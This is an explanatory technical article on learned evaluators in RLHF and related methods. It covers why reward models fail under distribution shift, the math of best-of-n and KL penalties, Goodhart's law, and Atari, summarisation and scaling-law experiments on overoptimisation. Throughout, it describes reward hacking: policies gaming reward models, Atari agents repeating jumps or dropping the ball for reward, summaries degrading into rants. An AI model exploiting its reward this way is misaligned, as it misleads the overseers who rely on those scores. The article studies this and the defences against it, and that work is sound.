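# Learned evaluators as reward functions, discriminators and data filters: failure outside the training distribution, and the defences tried

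## How a learned evaluator is trained, used and pushed off its training data

A learned evaluator is a model trained on examples to score or rank outputs. Reward models, discriminators, graders and quality filters are all learned evaluators. Engineers build one when they can recognise a good output, such as a faithful summary, a convincing photograph of a face or a web page worth reading, but cannot write down the rule that makes it good. They collect judged examples, fit a neural network to the judgments, and use the network's scores where human judgment would be too expensive or slow.

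The usual check on such a network is its held-out accuracy, the share of unseen examples from the training distribution that it judges correctly. Zhao (2026), in *From Approximation to Emergence*, describes the classical theory behind this check. For a supervised learning problem, defined by a probability distribution over inputs and labels, the theory concerns how large a sample must be before the trained predictor comes close to the best available one on that distribution. Neither the check nor the theory covers data from a different distribution. Distribution shift is a difference between an evaluator's training data and the data it later scores, and the common uses of learned evaluators tend to produce it.

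### Reward, discriminator, data filter

In reinforcement learning, an algorithm adjusts a model, called the policy, to raise a numerical reward. A reward model is a learned evaluator that supplies this number. It is usually trained on people's comparisons of pairs of outputs from an early version of the policy. It then has to score new outputs as the policy trains, and those outputs change because of its scores.

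A generative adversarial network consists of a generator, which produces samples, typically images, and a discriminator, which learns to tell them from real data. The discriminator trains on real items and the generator's current output, labelled by origin. The generator is then updated to raise the discriminator's score, so the discriminator next scores output it hasn't trained on. Training also does little to determine the discriminator's scores in the space between real and generated data, because the best discriminator for a fixed generator computes a ratio of two densities, which is undefined where neither kind of data falls.

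A quality filter decides which documents enter a training set. Engineers train it on a small set of documents that people or a language model have labelled good or bad, or that the engineers have sorted by origin (for example, reference works versus random web pages). They then run it on a much larger and more varied web crawl and keep the documents with the highest scores. The documents do not change in response to their scores, so the filter affects only which ones the next model learns from.

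Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, class discriminators and reward models together as static learned models that stand in for a true objective. The word "static" fits reward models better, because engineers normally keep training a discriminator alongside its generator.

### Learning a score from comparisons

Most reward models learn from pairs of answers, because people find it much easier to compare two answers than to write an ideal one. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026) gives an example from PRISM, a dataset of conversations that 1,500 people in 75 countries had with 21 language models. One participant asked who the South African president is. One model answered "Jacob Zuma". Another named Cyril Ramaphosa and added that political positions can change, so the latest sources are worth checking. The participant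 preferred the second answer.

The Bradley-Terry model turns many such choices into a scoring function. It assumes that each answer has a hidden score r, and that the chance of a person preferring answer A to answer B depends only on the difference between their scores:

P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Equal scores give a probability of 50%. A lead of one point gives 73%, two points 88% and three points 95%. The scoring function is trained to make the recorded choices as probable as possible by minimising the average of −log σ(r(preferred) − r(rejected)). A pair adds 0.05 to the loss if it is ranked correctly by three points, and 3.05 if it is ranked wrongly by the same margin.

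The formula uses only the differences between scores, so adding a constant to every score doesn't change the result. No value on this scale, including zero, has a special meaning, so no score marks an input as unlike anything in the training data.

To build the evaluator, engineers typically take a pretrained language model and replace its final layer, which predicts the next word, with one that outputs a single number. This score is a weighted sum of the features that the rest of the network computes from the text, 4,096 of them in the language model LLaMA 7B. If only the last layer is trained, fitting its weights amounts to logistic regression on the difference between two answers' features. As Liu and colleagues point out, comparisons can only determine the weights in directions that affect those differences. If the two answers in every training pair have the same value for some feature,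 that feature cancels out and the data leave its weight undetermined. An answer with an unusual value for that feature will still get a score, but nothing in the data supports it. In a real system the whole network is trained, and its initial weights determine what the comparisons do not, but there is no reason to expect the result to be correct.

A feature that does vary can still mislead a reward model. The preferred answer about South Africa is correct, but it is also longer and more cautious than the other, and one label isn't enough to determine which of these properties made it preferred. If longer answers are better in most of the training pairs, a reward model that relies on length will also do well on held-out pairs.

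### Optimising against the score

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) puts the reward model to work in a standard sequence. Engineers first fine-tune a pretrained language model on demonstrations written by people. The result serves as the reference policy, the starting point from which they measure drift. They collect comparisons between its outputs and fit a reward model. Finally a reinforcement learning algorithm, most often proximal policy optimisation, which limits the size of each update, adjusts the policy to maximise

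expected proxy score − τ × KL(policy ‖ reference policy)

The proxy score comes from the evaluator being optimised against, and the gold score comes from whatever represents the true objective in an experiment. The positive number τ sets the strength of the penalty.

The penalty uses KL divergence, which measures how far one distribution has moved from another. Here it is the average, over outputs drawn from the optimised policy, of the logarithm of the ratio between each output's probability under that policy and its probability under the reference policy. With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat. The divergence is zero when the two policies are identical. If every output of the new policy falls in a set that had a total probability of 1 in 100 under the reference policy, the divergence is at least log 100, or 4.6 nats.

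The penalised objective has an exact solution, a policy that multiplies each output's reference probability by e^(r/τ) and rescales the results to sum to one. Computing this policy directly is infeasible for a language model because the rescaling requires a sum over every possible text, so engineers use an iterative algorithm.

Best-of-n needs no training at all. It draws n outputs from the reference policy and keeps the one with the highest proxy score. Its divergence follows from a short calculation. Replace each output's score by its rank, expressed as a number u that is uniform between 0 and 1 under the reference policy. The largest of n such numbers has density n·u^(n−1). Averaging the logarithm of that density gives log n + (n−1) × E[log u], and under the new density E[log u] is −1/n. The result is

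KL = log n − (n−1)/n

or 1.4 nats at n = 10, 3.6 at n = 100 and 5.9 at n = 1,000. The growth is slow because each further nat requires about e times as many samples.

*Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) proves that this formula, which researchers long treated as exact, is only an upper bound. In its counterexample, a model has two equally likely outputs, one better than the other. As n grows, best-of-n converges on the better output and the true divergence never exceeds log 2, about 0.69 nats, while the formula grows without limit. If no output has a probability above δ, the formula overshoots by at most 2n(n−1)δ, so the error is small when every output is unlikely. This is often the case for long free-form answers but may not be for short ones.

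### Where the shift comes from

An evaluator can end up outside its training distribution when someone gives it a new kind of input. For example, a reward model trained on English questions might be given Korean ones, or a filter trained on encyclopedia articles might be given source code. Nobody has optimised these inputs to raise the evaluator's score, so it scores some too high and others too low. Labelling a fresh sample of the new inputs will measure these errors.

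Optimising a policy changes the distribution of its answers even when the prompts stay the same. Liu and colleagues explain that a policy trained against a learned reward may put probability on answers that were rare or absent in the preference data, so accurate prediction on the old distribution no longer guarantees accurate scores for the new answers. Training shifts the policy towards answers that score highly, either because they are good or because the evaluator overrates them. A labelled sample taken at the start of training will miss the answers that appear later.

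Selection is the least obvious source of distribution shift, because the pool does not change. In best-of-1,000, every candidate comes from the reference policy, possibly the same distribution that supplied the training pairs, but the winners follow a different distribution. Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, compare this to the winner's curse in auctions, where the highest bid tends to come from someone who overestimated the item's value. A quality filter that keeps the top few per cent of a crawl selects in the same way. Average error over the pool is therefore a poor guide, because only the error among the few selected items matters.

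These sources can occur together. A filter meets new kinds of document and also selects those with extreme scores, and a policy changes during training while its sampled outputs are compared by score. But a defence has to suit the source. Zhao notes that a guarantee of robustness may depend on a threat model that natural distribution shift does not imply. Likewise, good accuracy on Korean questions is no evidence of how an evaluator will perform after a long optimisation run.

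### A worked example

In a simple example, 99% of a policy's outputs resemble the evaluator's training data. Their true quality is spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the evaluator scores them exactly right. The other 1% are unlike the training data and have a true quality of 0, but the evaluator gives them a score of 2.

This evaluator is excellent by ordinary standards. Its mean absolute error is 0.02, and it ranks a random pair correctly whenever both outputs are familiar, which is 98% of the time. Accuracy that high would rarely be possible with human comparison data.

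With best-of-n, if any of the n candidates is unfamiliar, an unfamiliar one wins and the result has a true quality of 0. The chance that none is unfamiliar is 0.99^n, and the winner's quality is then the highest of n evenly spread qualities, which averages n/(n+1). The expected true quality is therefore 0.99^n × n/(n+1).

| n | Chance that an unfamiliar output wins | Expected proxy score | Expected true quality | KL by the formula (nats) | Exact KL (nats) |
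|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 0.52 | 0.50 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 10% | 1.01 | 0.82 | 1.40 | 1.40 |
| 100 | 63% | 1.63 | 0.36 | 3.62 | 3.59 |
| 500 | 99% | 1.99 | 0.01 | 5.22 | 4.57 |

True quality peaks at n = 9 and n = 10, which tie, and then collapses while the proxy score keeps rising. The stage where the proxy score rises but the gold score falls is called overoptimisation, and Gao and colleagues measured such a rise and fall with real reward models. Overoptimisation is a form of reward hacking, in which a policy exploits errors in its reward. The single peak fits a result by Khalaf and colleagues, who prove that under best-of-n the expected value of a bounded true reward either moves in one direction or turns exactly once as n grows.

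The failure in the example also appears in the win rate, which is how often the selected output beats a single random sample in a direct comparison. *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment* (Sriraman and Block, 2026) uses this measure and criticises earlier analyses for relying on expected quality, which is artificial because nobody observes quality on a numerical scale. At n = 100, the selected output wins 99% of the time by proxy score, matching the ceiling of n/(n+1) that Beirami and colleagues derive, but about 37% of the time by true quality, with ties counted as half.

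The unfamiliar outputs all tie at a score of 2, so with ties broken at random the exact divergence levels off at log 100, or 4.6 nats. A policy that produces only worthless outputs is therefore just 4.6 nats from the reference policy, which makes the last column of the table less reassuring than it looks. A limit on KL divergence restricts how far the policy can move from the reference policy, but it may still let the policy concentrate on a small set of bad outputs.

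The size of the evaluator's error affects the result under a KL penalty but not under best-of-n. Best-of-n uses only the ranking, so it would behave identically if the unfamiliar outputs scored 1.01 instead of 2. The exact solution of the penalised objective weights outputs by e^(r/τ), so a larger error gives the unfamiliar outputs much more weight. When they score 2, they make up 4% of the optimal policy's outputs at τ = 1 and 69% at τ = 0.25, where expected quality has fallen to 0.24, and no choice of τ raises expected quality above 0.57. When they score 1.01, setting τ = 0.1 gives an expected quality of about 0.81, nearly as good as the best-of-n peak.

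A rate of 1% is unrealistically high, because any sizeable labelled sample would contain such outputs and the evaluator would probably learn to mark them down. If they are one in a million instead, the evaluator ranks 99.9998% of pairs correctly, and a training set of 100,000 comparisons will most likely contain none of them. The expected quality then peaks at 0.998, at n = 1,000, and falls back to 0.37 by n = 1,000,000. The peak is generally near one over the square root of the bad outputs' frequency, so making them ten thousand times rarer raises the safe n only a hundredfold. Few people will ever run best-of-1,000,000, but reinforcement learning can reach the same failure with less compute, because its updates start to make an overrated output common after only a few samples of it.

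### Goodhart's law and its four kinds

The general name for this pattern is Goodhart's law, which comes from economics. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) traces it from Charles Goodhart's 1975 remark about monetary policy, through a reformulation by Keith Hoskin, to Marilyn Strathern, who popularized it in the 1990s. Goodhart argued that a statistical regularity tends to break down once someone uses it for control. The modern wording is "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure."

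That sentence covers several mechanisms. Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, distinguish four.

Regressional Goodhart occurs when a proxy equals the goal plus noise, because selecting for a high proxy also selects for high noise. *Embedded Agency* (2019) gives the example of drafting basketball players on height alone. Tall players are better on average, but the tallest candidate is seldom the best. If quality and noise are independent, normally distributed and equally variable, an output whose proxy score is two points above average has an expected true quality only one point above average. The relation between score and quality is the same at every score, so this is not distribution shift, and anyone who knows the variances can correct for it. It also cannot produce the collapse in the table, because under these assumptions a higher proxy score always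 means a higher expected quality.

Extremal Goodhart occurs when selection pushes into a region where the relation observed in the training data no longer holds. Suppose that longer answers were better throughout that data, and the reward model learned to score them higher. Beyond some length not found in the data, extra words stop helping but the score keeps rising. Manheim and Garrabrant distinguish two causes. The learned relation may have been a simplification that was adequate only in the observed range, or the world may work differently outside that range, as when a wind gauge reads too low at speeds above those it was designed for. Both are distribution shift in the ordinary sense, and the unfamiliar 1% in the worked example is a case of extremal Goodhart. *Embedded Agency* compares the difference between regressional and extremal Goodhart to the difference between interpolation and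 extrapolation.

Causal Goodhart occurs when someone intervenes on the proxy without affecting what made it a good indicator. For example, length may have correlated with quality in the training data only because informative answers run long. Padding an answer then adds length but no information, so the proxy fails even at ordinary lengths. This is a subtler kind of distribution shift, because each feature may stay within its usual range while the combination of features and quality changes. Sources disagree about what counts as causal Goodhart. Gao and colleagues use the term whenever selection on length yields longer answers that are no better. Manheim and Garrabrant require an intervention, so they hold that selection from an existing pool can worsen regressional or extremal Goodhart but is never causal. Under their definition, training a policy can produce causal Goodhart but best-of-n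 sampling cannot.

Adversarial Goodhart involves another agent with its own goals. In the standard example, British authorities in India supposedly offered a bounty on dead cobras, and people bred cobras to collect it. This is distribution shift, because breeding cobras changes the population that the measure applies to. If an agent only worsens noise that was already there, there is little or no shift.

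Gao and colleagues expected extremal error to be the main cause of the falling gold scores in their experiments, and thought their 2022 models were too weak for adversarial strategies. They argued partly by elimination. Regressional error cannot make gold scores fall if quality is normally distributed and the noise is normal or tightly bounded, so either another kind of error was at work or the noise broke those assumptions. Noise with occasional enormous values would break them while barely changing held-out accuracy.

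## Reward models judged by people: Atari games and summaries

Researchers encountered overoptimisation several years before Gao and colleagues measured it, and some of the clearest early cases came from video games. Because an Atari game keeps its own score, an experimenter can black out that score on the screen, train an agent (a policy that acts in an environment) on a reward model instead, and use the game's score as the gold score. Few tasks provide a gold score so easily. When researchers applied the same methods to written summaries, people had to supply both the training labels and the final evaluation.

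### Learning from one-second clips

In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), Christiano, Leike and colleagues trained agents on seven Atari games and eight simulated robotics tasks without showing them the true reward. Instead, a neural network called the reward predictor assigned rewards to the agent's behaviour, and a standard reinforcement learning algorithm trained the agent to increase them. Meanwhile, a person watched pairs of one- to two-second clips of that behaviour and picked the better clip, called a tie or declined to compare them. The predictor kept training on these answers while the agent learned from the updated rewards.

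The predictor is a Bradley-Terry reward model, except that it scores every moment of play and the formula compares the sums of those scores over two clips. A comparison therefore shows which clip was better as a whole, but not which moment made it better.

The method needed little labour. Contractors took three to five seconds per comparison and saw less than 1% of what the agents did. In the robotics tasks, agents trained on 700 comparisons came close to the results of ordinary reinforcement learning on the true reward. Backflips had no existing reward function, but a simulated one-legged robot learned to do them from 900 comparisons, which took less than an hour of work.

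Christiano and colleagues collected human comparisons throughout training. On Atari, they collected the first 500 from an agent with random weights and the rest at a decreasing rate. They trained the reward predictor on only the latest 3,000 comparisons, so that new ones would carry enough weight if the agent's behaviour had changed.

A set of experiments removed parts of the method one at a time to find out which mattered. A program that could read the true reward answered the queries, which ruled out human error. One variant, the offline predictor, collected every comparison at the start of training. It performed poorly, despite having 5,000 comparisons per Atari game, nearly as many as the standard method's 5,500. In Pong, it sometimes produced an agent that avoided losing points but did not try to win any, which led to extremely long volleys that repeated the same sequence of events.

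Christiano and colleagues explain that the agent's situations changed during training, so the predictor had captured only part of the reward. A random Pong player loses many points and wins few, so the early clips probably showed much more about missing the ball than about beating the opponent. Once the agent stopped missing, it spent its time in long rallies that the labelled clips hardly covered. This is a milder failure than overoptimisation, since the agent ignored something that the predictor had never learned to value. The timing of the labels is the likely cause, because all of them were correct and there were nearly as many of them.

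### Freezing a reward model that had worked

Ibarz, Leike and colleagues (2018), in *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*, tested on nine games whether a successful reward model could be reused. They gave each agent a few recordings of expert play to start from. Training lasted 50 million steps and used up to 6,800 comparisons, with the reward model held fixed for 100,000 steps between updates. In most runs, a program again labelled the comparisons using the game's score. The researchers then froze the reward model from the best run in each game and trained a new agent on it from scratch.

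The new agent did not do significantly better in any game than agents whose reward model was still learning, even though having a finished reward model from its first step should have made its job easier. It did much worse in Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye. In plots of one run from each of these three games, the total reward given by the reward model climbs throughout training while the game score falls sharply.

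The frozen reward model had already guided one agent to a good score. The comparisons used to train the model came from that agent's behaviour as it learned, so a new agent could learn differently and reach behaviour that no comparison covered. A good result with one policy is therefore weak evidence that a reward model is safe to optimise with another.

Ibarz and colleagues trace the loopholes partly to timing. The learned reward generally tracked the game's reward well over 1,000 steps, but less closely over 25 steps, the length of one clip. Suppose a reward model rewards jumping towards a key but not picking it up. In ordinary play, almost every jump ends with the agent taking the key, so the two reward totals agree. But an agent that repeatedly jumps and backs off can collect the learned reward indefinitely without taking the key. In Manheim and Garrabrant's terms, this would be causal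 Goodhart, because jumping was a reliable sign of success only until the policy began jumping for the reward alone.

Freezing the reward model does not always do harm, as the other six games suggest. *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL* (2026) includes a similar test on simulated tasks. A frozen reward model was good enough on tasks where its early training data had already let it capture the true reward, but on the others the agent hacked the reward and its performance collapsed. An engineer may not be able to distinguish the two cases in advance from held-out accuracy.

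When labelling continued during training, Ibarz and colleagues found that the reward model's total sometimes rose temporarily while the game score dropped, especially when the labels were noisy. Persistent reward hacking appeared only when feedback was frozen. They conclude that online labels effectively prevent reward hacking in Atari games, but they do not extend this claim to other settings.

### Summaries that people stopped liking

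Stiennon and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, applied the standard RLHF sequence to language models that summarised Reddit posts. To find out how far they could optimise against the reward model, they trained policies against an early version of it, using KL penalties of different strengths. Labellers then compared each policy's summaries with those written by the original posters.

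Light optimisation improved the summaries. With further optimisation, human preference for them fell short of the reward model's predictions, then declined, and eventually the reward model's scores were anti-correlated with human preference. The most heavily optimised policy had a KL divergence of 250 nats from the reference policy. For a summary of 50 tokens (words or pieces of words), that is 5 nats per token, so a typical token was about 150 times as likely under the new policy as under the old one. By the standard formula, best-of-n would need around 10^109 samples to reach the same divergence.

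The summaries at that distance were bizarre. Given a post by a 28-year-old man who wanted to learn gymnastics, the policy produced a misspelt rant, full of question marks, about a man stubbornly putting off his hobby to the detriment of his fitness. The rant ended with a profane plea to change some unspecified policy. It is recognisably about the post and sounds urgent, and a reward model trained on sensible summaries may have learned to score both qualities highly without needing to penalise the rant's other features.

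The learned reward was still a better target for optimisation than ROUGE, a standard automatic metric that counts the words and phrases a summary shares with a human-written one. When Stiennon and colleagues selected summaries by ROUGE, human preference peaked after less optimisation, and at a lower level, than when they selected by the reward model.

### Fresh labels on the current policy's outputs

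All these experiments suggest the same defence. Engineers train a reward model on the reference policy's outputs and optimise a policy against it for a limited time. They then sample pairs of outputs from the new policy, ask people to compare them, add the answers to the dataset and retrain the reward model. They optimise against the retrained model and repeat the cycle for as long as the budget allows.

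This works because optimisation makes overrated outputs common. An exploit too rare to appear in the original comparisons turns up repeatedly in the new ones, people mark it down, and the next reward model learns to score it lower. The new comparisons also supply examples of good outputs. *RLHF Deciphered* (2024) explains that the initial model's outputs mostly deserve low rewards, so the first reward model has little basis for judging better ones.

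How often to relabel depends largely on how much labour and computation it takes. The program in the Atari experiments answered after every 100,000 steps, but Ibarz and colleagues' human labellers answered only about every six hours, or every twelve updates of the reward model. Engineers can retrain discriminators at every step because the labels require no human work. Updates are much less frequent with language models. *Online Iterative Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with General Preference Model* (2024) formalises the process in large batches, because updating a language model after each comparison would take too much computation. Stiennon and colleagues also worked in batches, alternating between rounds of labelling and retraining on everything they had collected.

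Researchers have used the same cycle with agents that act on spoken or written requests. *Improving Multimodal Interactive Agents with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022) describes two rounds on a tower-building task, beginning with 55,000 episodes in which people asked an agent to build a particular kind of tower. It leaves open how best to interleave training with data collection.

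*Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) describes the best-known early use of repeated reward model retraining in a general assistant. The reward model was less reliable at high scores, where it had little data. Roughly every week, the researchers had crowdworkers compare responses from their best current policies, added the new comparisons to the old ones, and trained a new reward model and a new policy. They called this iterated online RLHF, although "online" is slightly misleading because each round trained a new model instead of continuing to train the old one.

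Reinforcement learning also tends to make a policy's outputs less varied, which would have narrowed the new data. Bai and colleagues partly offset this by deploying several snapshots of the policy at once, from different rounds and different points within a training run.

Crowdworkers clearly preferred the resulting models to ones trained only on the original, static dataset. To separate the effect of newer data from that of more data, Bai and colleagues also trained two policies from datasets of equal size, one containing only the original comparisons and the other a mixture that included later rounds. Crowdworkers preferred the policy trained on the mixture, so the improvement was not due only to the amount of data.

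### Four rounds of retraining

Gao and colleagues had derived a prediction for the gain from k rounds of retraining, but measuring that gain requires many complete training runs. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi, 2025) reports such runs with small models. The policy had 410 million parameters and most of the reward models had 70 million. A reward model with 7 billion parameters stood in for the human labellers and supplied the gold score.

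In each round, the current policy wrote two answers to each of 1,000 instructions from AlpacaFarm, a set of prompts built for such simulations. The large model chose one answer from each pair. Wolf and colleagues then trained a new small reward model on these choices and ran proximal policy optimisation for 6,000 steps with a very weak KL penalty. They ran four rounds and repeated nearly every configuration with eight random seeds. They varied how they combined the comparisons from different rounds, how they combined the reward models, and which policy each round started from.

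After a single round, the policy's gold score dropped sharply beyond about 200 nats of divergence and became negative. After four rounds that each restarted from the reference policy, gold scores stayed positive even at high divergence. Pooling the comparisons from all rounds worked best, most clearly between 50 and 200 nats.

Pooling gives the fourth reward model four times as much data as the first, so some of its advantage must come from having more data. But the reward models trained only on the latest 1,000 comparisons had no more data than the first-round model, and they still prevented the collapse. This agrees with the equal-sized comparison by Bai and colleagues, and together the two results are fairly strong evidence that labels on current outputs are more useful than the same number of old ones.

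The gains shrank with each round and, for most methods, levelled off after the third. Some overoptimisation remained after the fourth round in every configuration. Averaging the reward models from successive rounds did little better than using the latest one, at least at the smaller size.

Wolf and colleagues got the most reliable results by discarding the optimised policy after each round and restarting from the reference policy. When they continued from the latest policy instead, it overoptimised again in the second round, and its mean gold score did not rise above zero in the third or fourth, although its reward model was receiving new data. Long optimisation had left its outputs with too little variety. Starting from a point between the old and new policies gave steady improvement on average, but the worst runs still failed to recover. A better reward model can only reinforce good answers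 that the policy still produces, so relabelling is much more useful before a policy has overoptimised than afterwards.

These numbers come from models far smaller than any current assistant, so three rounds may not be a general limit. The simulated labeller is also correct by definition, which makes relabelling look more effective than it would be with real labellers, who make mistakes.

### What fresh labels cannot fix

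Relabelling brings the reward model closer to the labellers' judgment. If that judgment is systematically wrong, more labels make the reward model reproduce the error more closely.

Ibarz and colleagues saw this when people replaced the program as labellers. In Montezuma's Revenge, the labellers marked down clips in which the character died, although the game does not penalise death, and the agent became passive. In Pong and Breakout, they cared more about hitting the ball than about scoring. The reward model learned this preference so well that the agent could sometimes gain reward by dropping the ball to get an easy hit when play restarted. Labelling was online in all these runs, but further comparisons from the same people would have contained the same preferences.

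Random mistakes are less serious. The labellers made them in 5% to 10% of comparisons, which had only a minor effect in most games. Random mistakes pull the average recorded preference towards 50% without reversing it, so enough comparisons will average them out. Montezuma's Revenge was again an exception, probably because its rewards are rare. Most pairs of clips contain no reward, which leaves few informative labels to outweigh the bad ones.

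In an earlier summarisation project at OpenAI, labellers had given high marks to summaries that the researchers considered poor. To reduce such systematic errors, Stiennon and colleagues gave their labellers detailed instructions and regular feedback, and tracked how often they agreed with researchers. Labellers ended up agreeing with researchers on about 77% of comparisons, while researchers agreed with one another on about 73%. However, mistakes that both groups make, such as trusting a fluent summary of a post they have misread, do not lower the agreement rate.

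The problem is worse if the policy can influence the source of the labels. In *Modification-Considering Value Learning*, the reward model's training data included a bonus that the agent obtained by hacking. A reward model that kept learning from this data would have learned to predict the bonus, so freezing it was safer, unlike in the Atari work.

Even with accurate labellers, the policy can exploit the reward model between updates, because the reward model stays fixed during each round while the policy keeps changing. Wolf and colleagues compared the full distributions of proxy and gold scores as well as their averages. In every round, the two distributions moved apart again at high divergence, once the policy had moved beyond the outputs used to train the latest reward model.

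Sampling adds to the difficulty because people can only correct the outputs they see. If one output in 10,000 exploits the reward model, a batch of 1,000 pairs has an 82% chance of containing no such output. Optimisation can still make these outputs common before anyone has labelled one, as in the worked example of the previous section. Shorter rounds limit the damage but require more frequent labelling. If the policy is already in use, relabelling its outputs means accepting some exposure to the exploit in the meantime.

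Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026) go further in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, arguing that repeated retraining often leaves the policy and its evaluator with the same blind spots. The four-round experiment offers limited evidence against this, since the gap between proxy and gold scores narrowed, but its labeller had no blind spots by construction. The claim is more plausible with human labellers, because training a policy to win comparisons would favour faults that people consistently miss, and those faults would survive every round of labelling.

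## Reward models judged by a larger reward model: how overoptimisation scales

Human judgments showed that summaries improve and then deteriorate under optimisation, but they are too expensive to collect for the whole curve. Fitting a formula to the curve requires accurate gold scores at many degrees of optimisation, for many reward models. Gao and colleagues obtained these scores by replacing the human labellers with a large reward model. Other researchers have since reused the design, most recently to study how much optimisation a given amount of preference data can support.

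### A gold model in place of labellers

The gold model had 6 billion parameters and came from InstructGPT, an OpenAI project that trained language models to follow written instructions. The policy, usually a 1.2-billion-parameter model of the GPT-3 family fine-tuned on human demonstrations, wrote pairs of answers to a wide range of instructions. The gold model scored both answers, and the higher-scoring one was always labelled as preferred, so the 100,000 comparisons contained no label noise. Gao and colleagues trained proxy reward models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters on 90,000 of these comparisons and kept the rest for validation.

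They then optimised the policy against each proxy, using proximal policy optimisation (PPO) or best-of-n, and scored the results with the gold model. They did not use the gold scores in the optimisation. Afterwards they shifted every model's scores so that the reference policy averaged zero, and scaled the gold scores to a variance of 1. A gold score of 1 therefore means about one standard deviation better than the reference policy's average answer.

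This design treats the gold model's scores as correct by definition, though individual scores can look odd. One prompt was the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" With a 12-million-parameter proxy, best-of-10 returned "A sponge", which had a gold score of 0.48. Best-of-100 returned a description of a tornado, which raised the proxy score from 0.23 to 0.90 but lowered the gold score to −0.34. Best-of-30,000 returned a description of a pothole, which had a gold score of 0.55, higher than the sponge's.

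Gao and colleagues acknowledge that a mismatch between the labels and what people want is a further source of overoptimisation, which their experiment can't measure. They also warn that reward models' scores may be substantially correlated with one another, so a proxy may agree with a gold model more closely than it would agree with people. If so, policies trained on human labels could start to deteriorate sooner than the curves suggest.

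### The two laws

Let d be the square root of the KL divergence between the optimised policy and the reference policy. Gao and colleagues use the square root because KL divergence behaves like a squared distance. They found that the gold score follows

best-of-n: R(d) = d(a − b·d)

reinforcement learning: R(d) = d(a − b·log d)

where a and b are positive numbers fitted separately for each method and reward model. In both formulas a represents the gain from optimisation and b the loss that eventually overtakes it. The loss grows faster under best-of-n, because d grows faster than its logarithm.

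Setting the slope to zero gives the peak of each curve. For best-of-n, the slope is a − 2bd, so the gold score peaks at d = a/(2b), with a height of a²/(4b). It returns to zero at twice that distance, which is four times the KL divergence at the peak. For reinforcement learning, the slope is a − b·log d − b, so the score peaks at d = e^(a/b − 1), with a height of b times that distance. It returns to zero at e times the peak distance, or about 7.4 times the KL divergence at the peak.

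The table gives an example of this with invented coefficients. For best-of-n, a = 1 and b = 0.25. For reinforcement learning, a = 0.45 and b = 0.15.

| KL divergence (nats) | n needed for best-of-n | Gold score, best-of-n | Gold score, reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | 0.75 | 0.45 |
| 4 | 147 | 1.00 (peak) | 0.69 |
| 9 | 22,000 | 0.75 | 0.86 |
| 16 | 24 million | 0.00 | 0.97 |
| 55 | out of reach | – | 1.11 (peak) |
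| 100 | out of reach | – | 1.05 |
| 403 | out of reach | – | 0.00 |

With these numbers, best-of-n works best at about 150 samples, and 22,000 samples do no better than 6. Reinforcement learning has a much flatter peak. Raising the divergence from 55 to about 100 nats lowers the score by only 0.06.

In the experiments, the gold score also rose and then fell over a much larger range of KL divergence under reinforcement learning than under best-of-n. Best-of-n searches close to the reference policy. Under PPO without a KL penalty, divergence grows roughly with the square of the number of training steps, and some of it comes from changes that affect neither the proxy score nor the gold score. Gao and colleagues conclude that KL divergence is a poor way to compare the amount of optimisation between methods. The two methods looked much more alike when they plotted gold score against proxy score,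 although reinforcement learning started with a larger gap between the scores and reached a higher peak gold score.

Gao and colleagues chose the form of the best-of-n law when they had results only up to n = 1,000, or about 6 nats. The law then accurately predicted gold scores in new runs up to n = 60,000, or about 10 nats. The reinforcement learning law also extrapolated well from low divergence to high, but this is weaker evidence because they had not fixed its form in advance. The reinforcement learning law also can't be exact near the origin, where its slope is infinite. A version with log(1 + d) avoids this problem but extrapolated substantially worse.

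"Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization" found no satisfactory formula for the proxy score. This is a practical drawback because, outside such experiments, the proxy score is the only one engineers can see without extra evaluation.

### Larger reward models, more data, larger policies

With the policy and the data held fixed, both best-of-n coefficients changed smoothly as the reward model grew, roughly in line with the logarithm of its parameter count. For reinforcement learning, the same value of the coefficient a worked for every reward model, and only b fell with size. The reinforcement learning peak depends exponentially on a/b, so a small reduction in b can have a large effect. In the invented example, cutting b by a tenth moves the peak from 55 to 106 nats and raises it by about a quarter. The same cut under best-of-n moves the peak from 4 to 4.9 nats and raises it by a ninth.

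More comparisons also gave higher gold scores and less overoptimisation, but only above a threshold of about 2,000. Below that, reward models of every size did little better than chance. Adding new comparisons helped more than repeating the same ones. One pass over 2,000 comparisons gave a validation loss of 0.686, where guessing gives 0.693. Four passes over the same 2,000 gave 0.684, while one pass over 8,000 different comparisons gave 0.655. Larger reward models did not need many fewer comparisons to pass the threshold, though Gao and colleagues note that this contradicts other results inside OpenAI and may be peculiar to their setup.

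"Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization" hypothesises that two reward models with equal validation loss hold up equally well under optimisation, regardless of their size and the amount of data they were trained on. Its results offer weak evidence for this. If the hypothesis holds, validation loss could be used to rank reward models trained on the same kind of data, but finding how far a policy can safely be optimised against any of them would still require scores from the larger "gold" reward model.

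Policy size had little effect on overoptimisation, although one might expect a more capable policy to find a reward model's errors sooner. A 6-billion-parameter policy started from a better position than a 1.2-billion-parameter one and gained less from optimisation, but its gold score peaked at almost the same KL divergence, with almost the same gap between proxy and gold scores. One hypothesis is that reinforcement learning with a reward model only reweights what the reference policy already knows, so a larger policy just begins with a better model of the human demonstrations. Two policy sizes are too few to establish a trend, and both policies were far less capable than current models.

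### Why b may measure error outside the training data

Gao and colleagues use the Goodhart categories to interpret the two coefficients. The proxy score rises roughly in a straight line with d, and noise alone would make the gold score rise along a shallower line. They therefore attribute the difference between the proxy's slope and a to regressional Goodhart.

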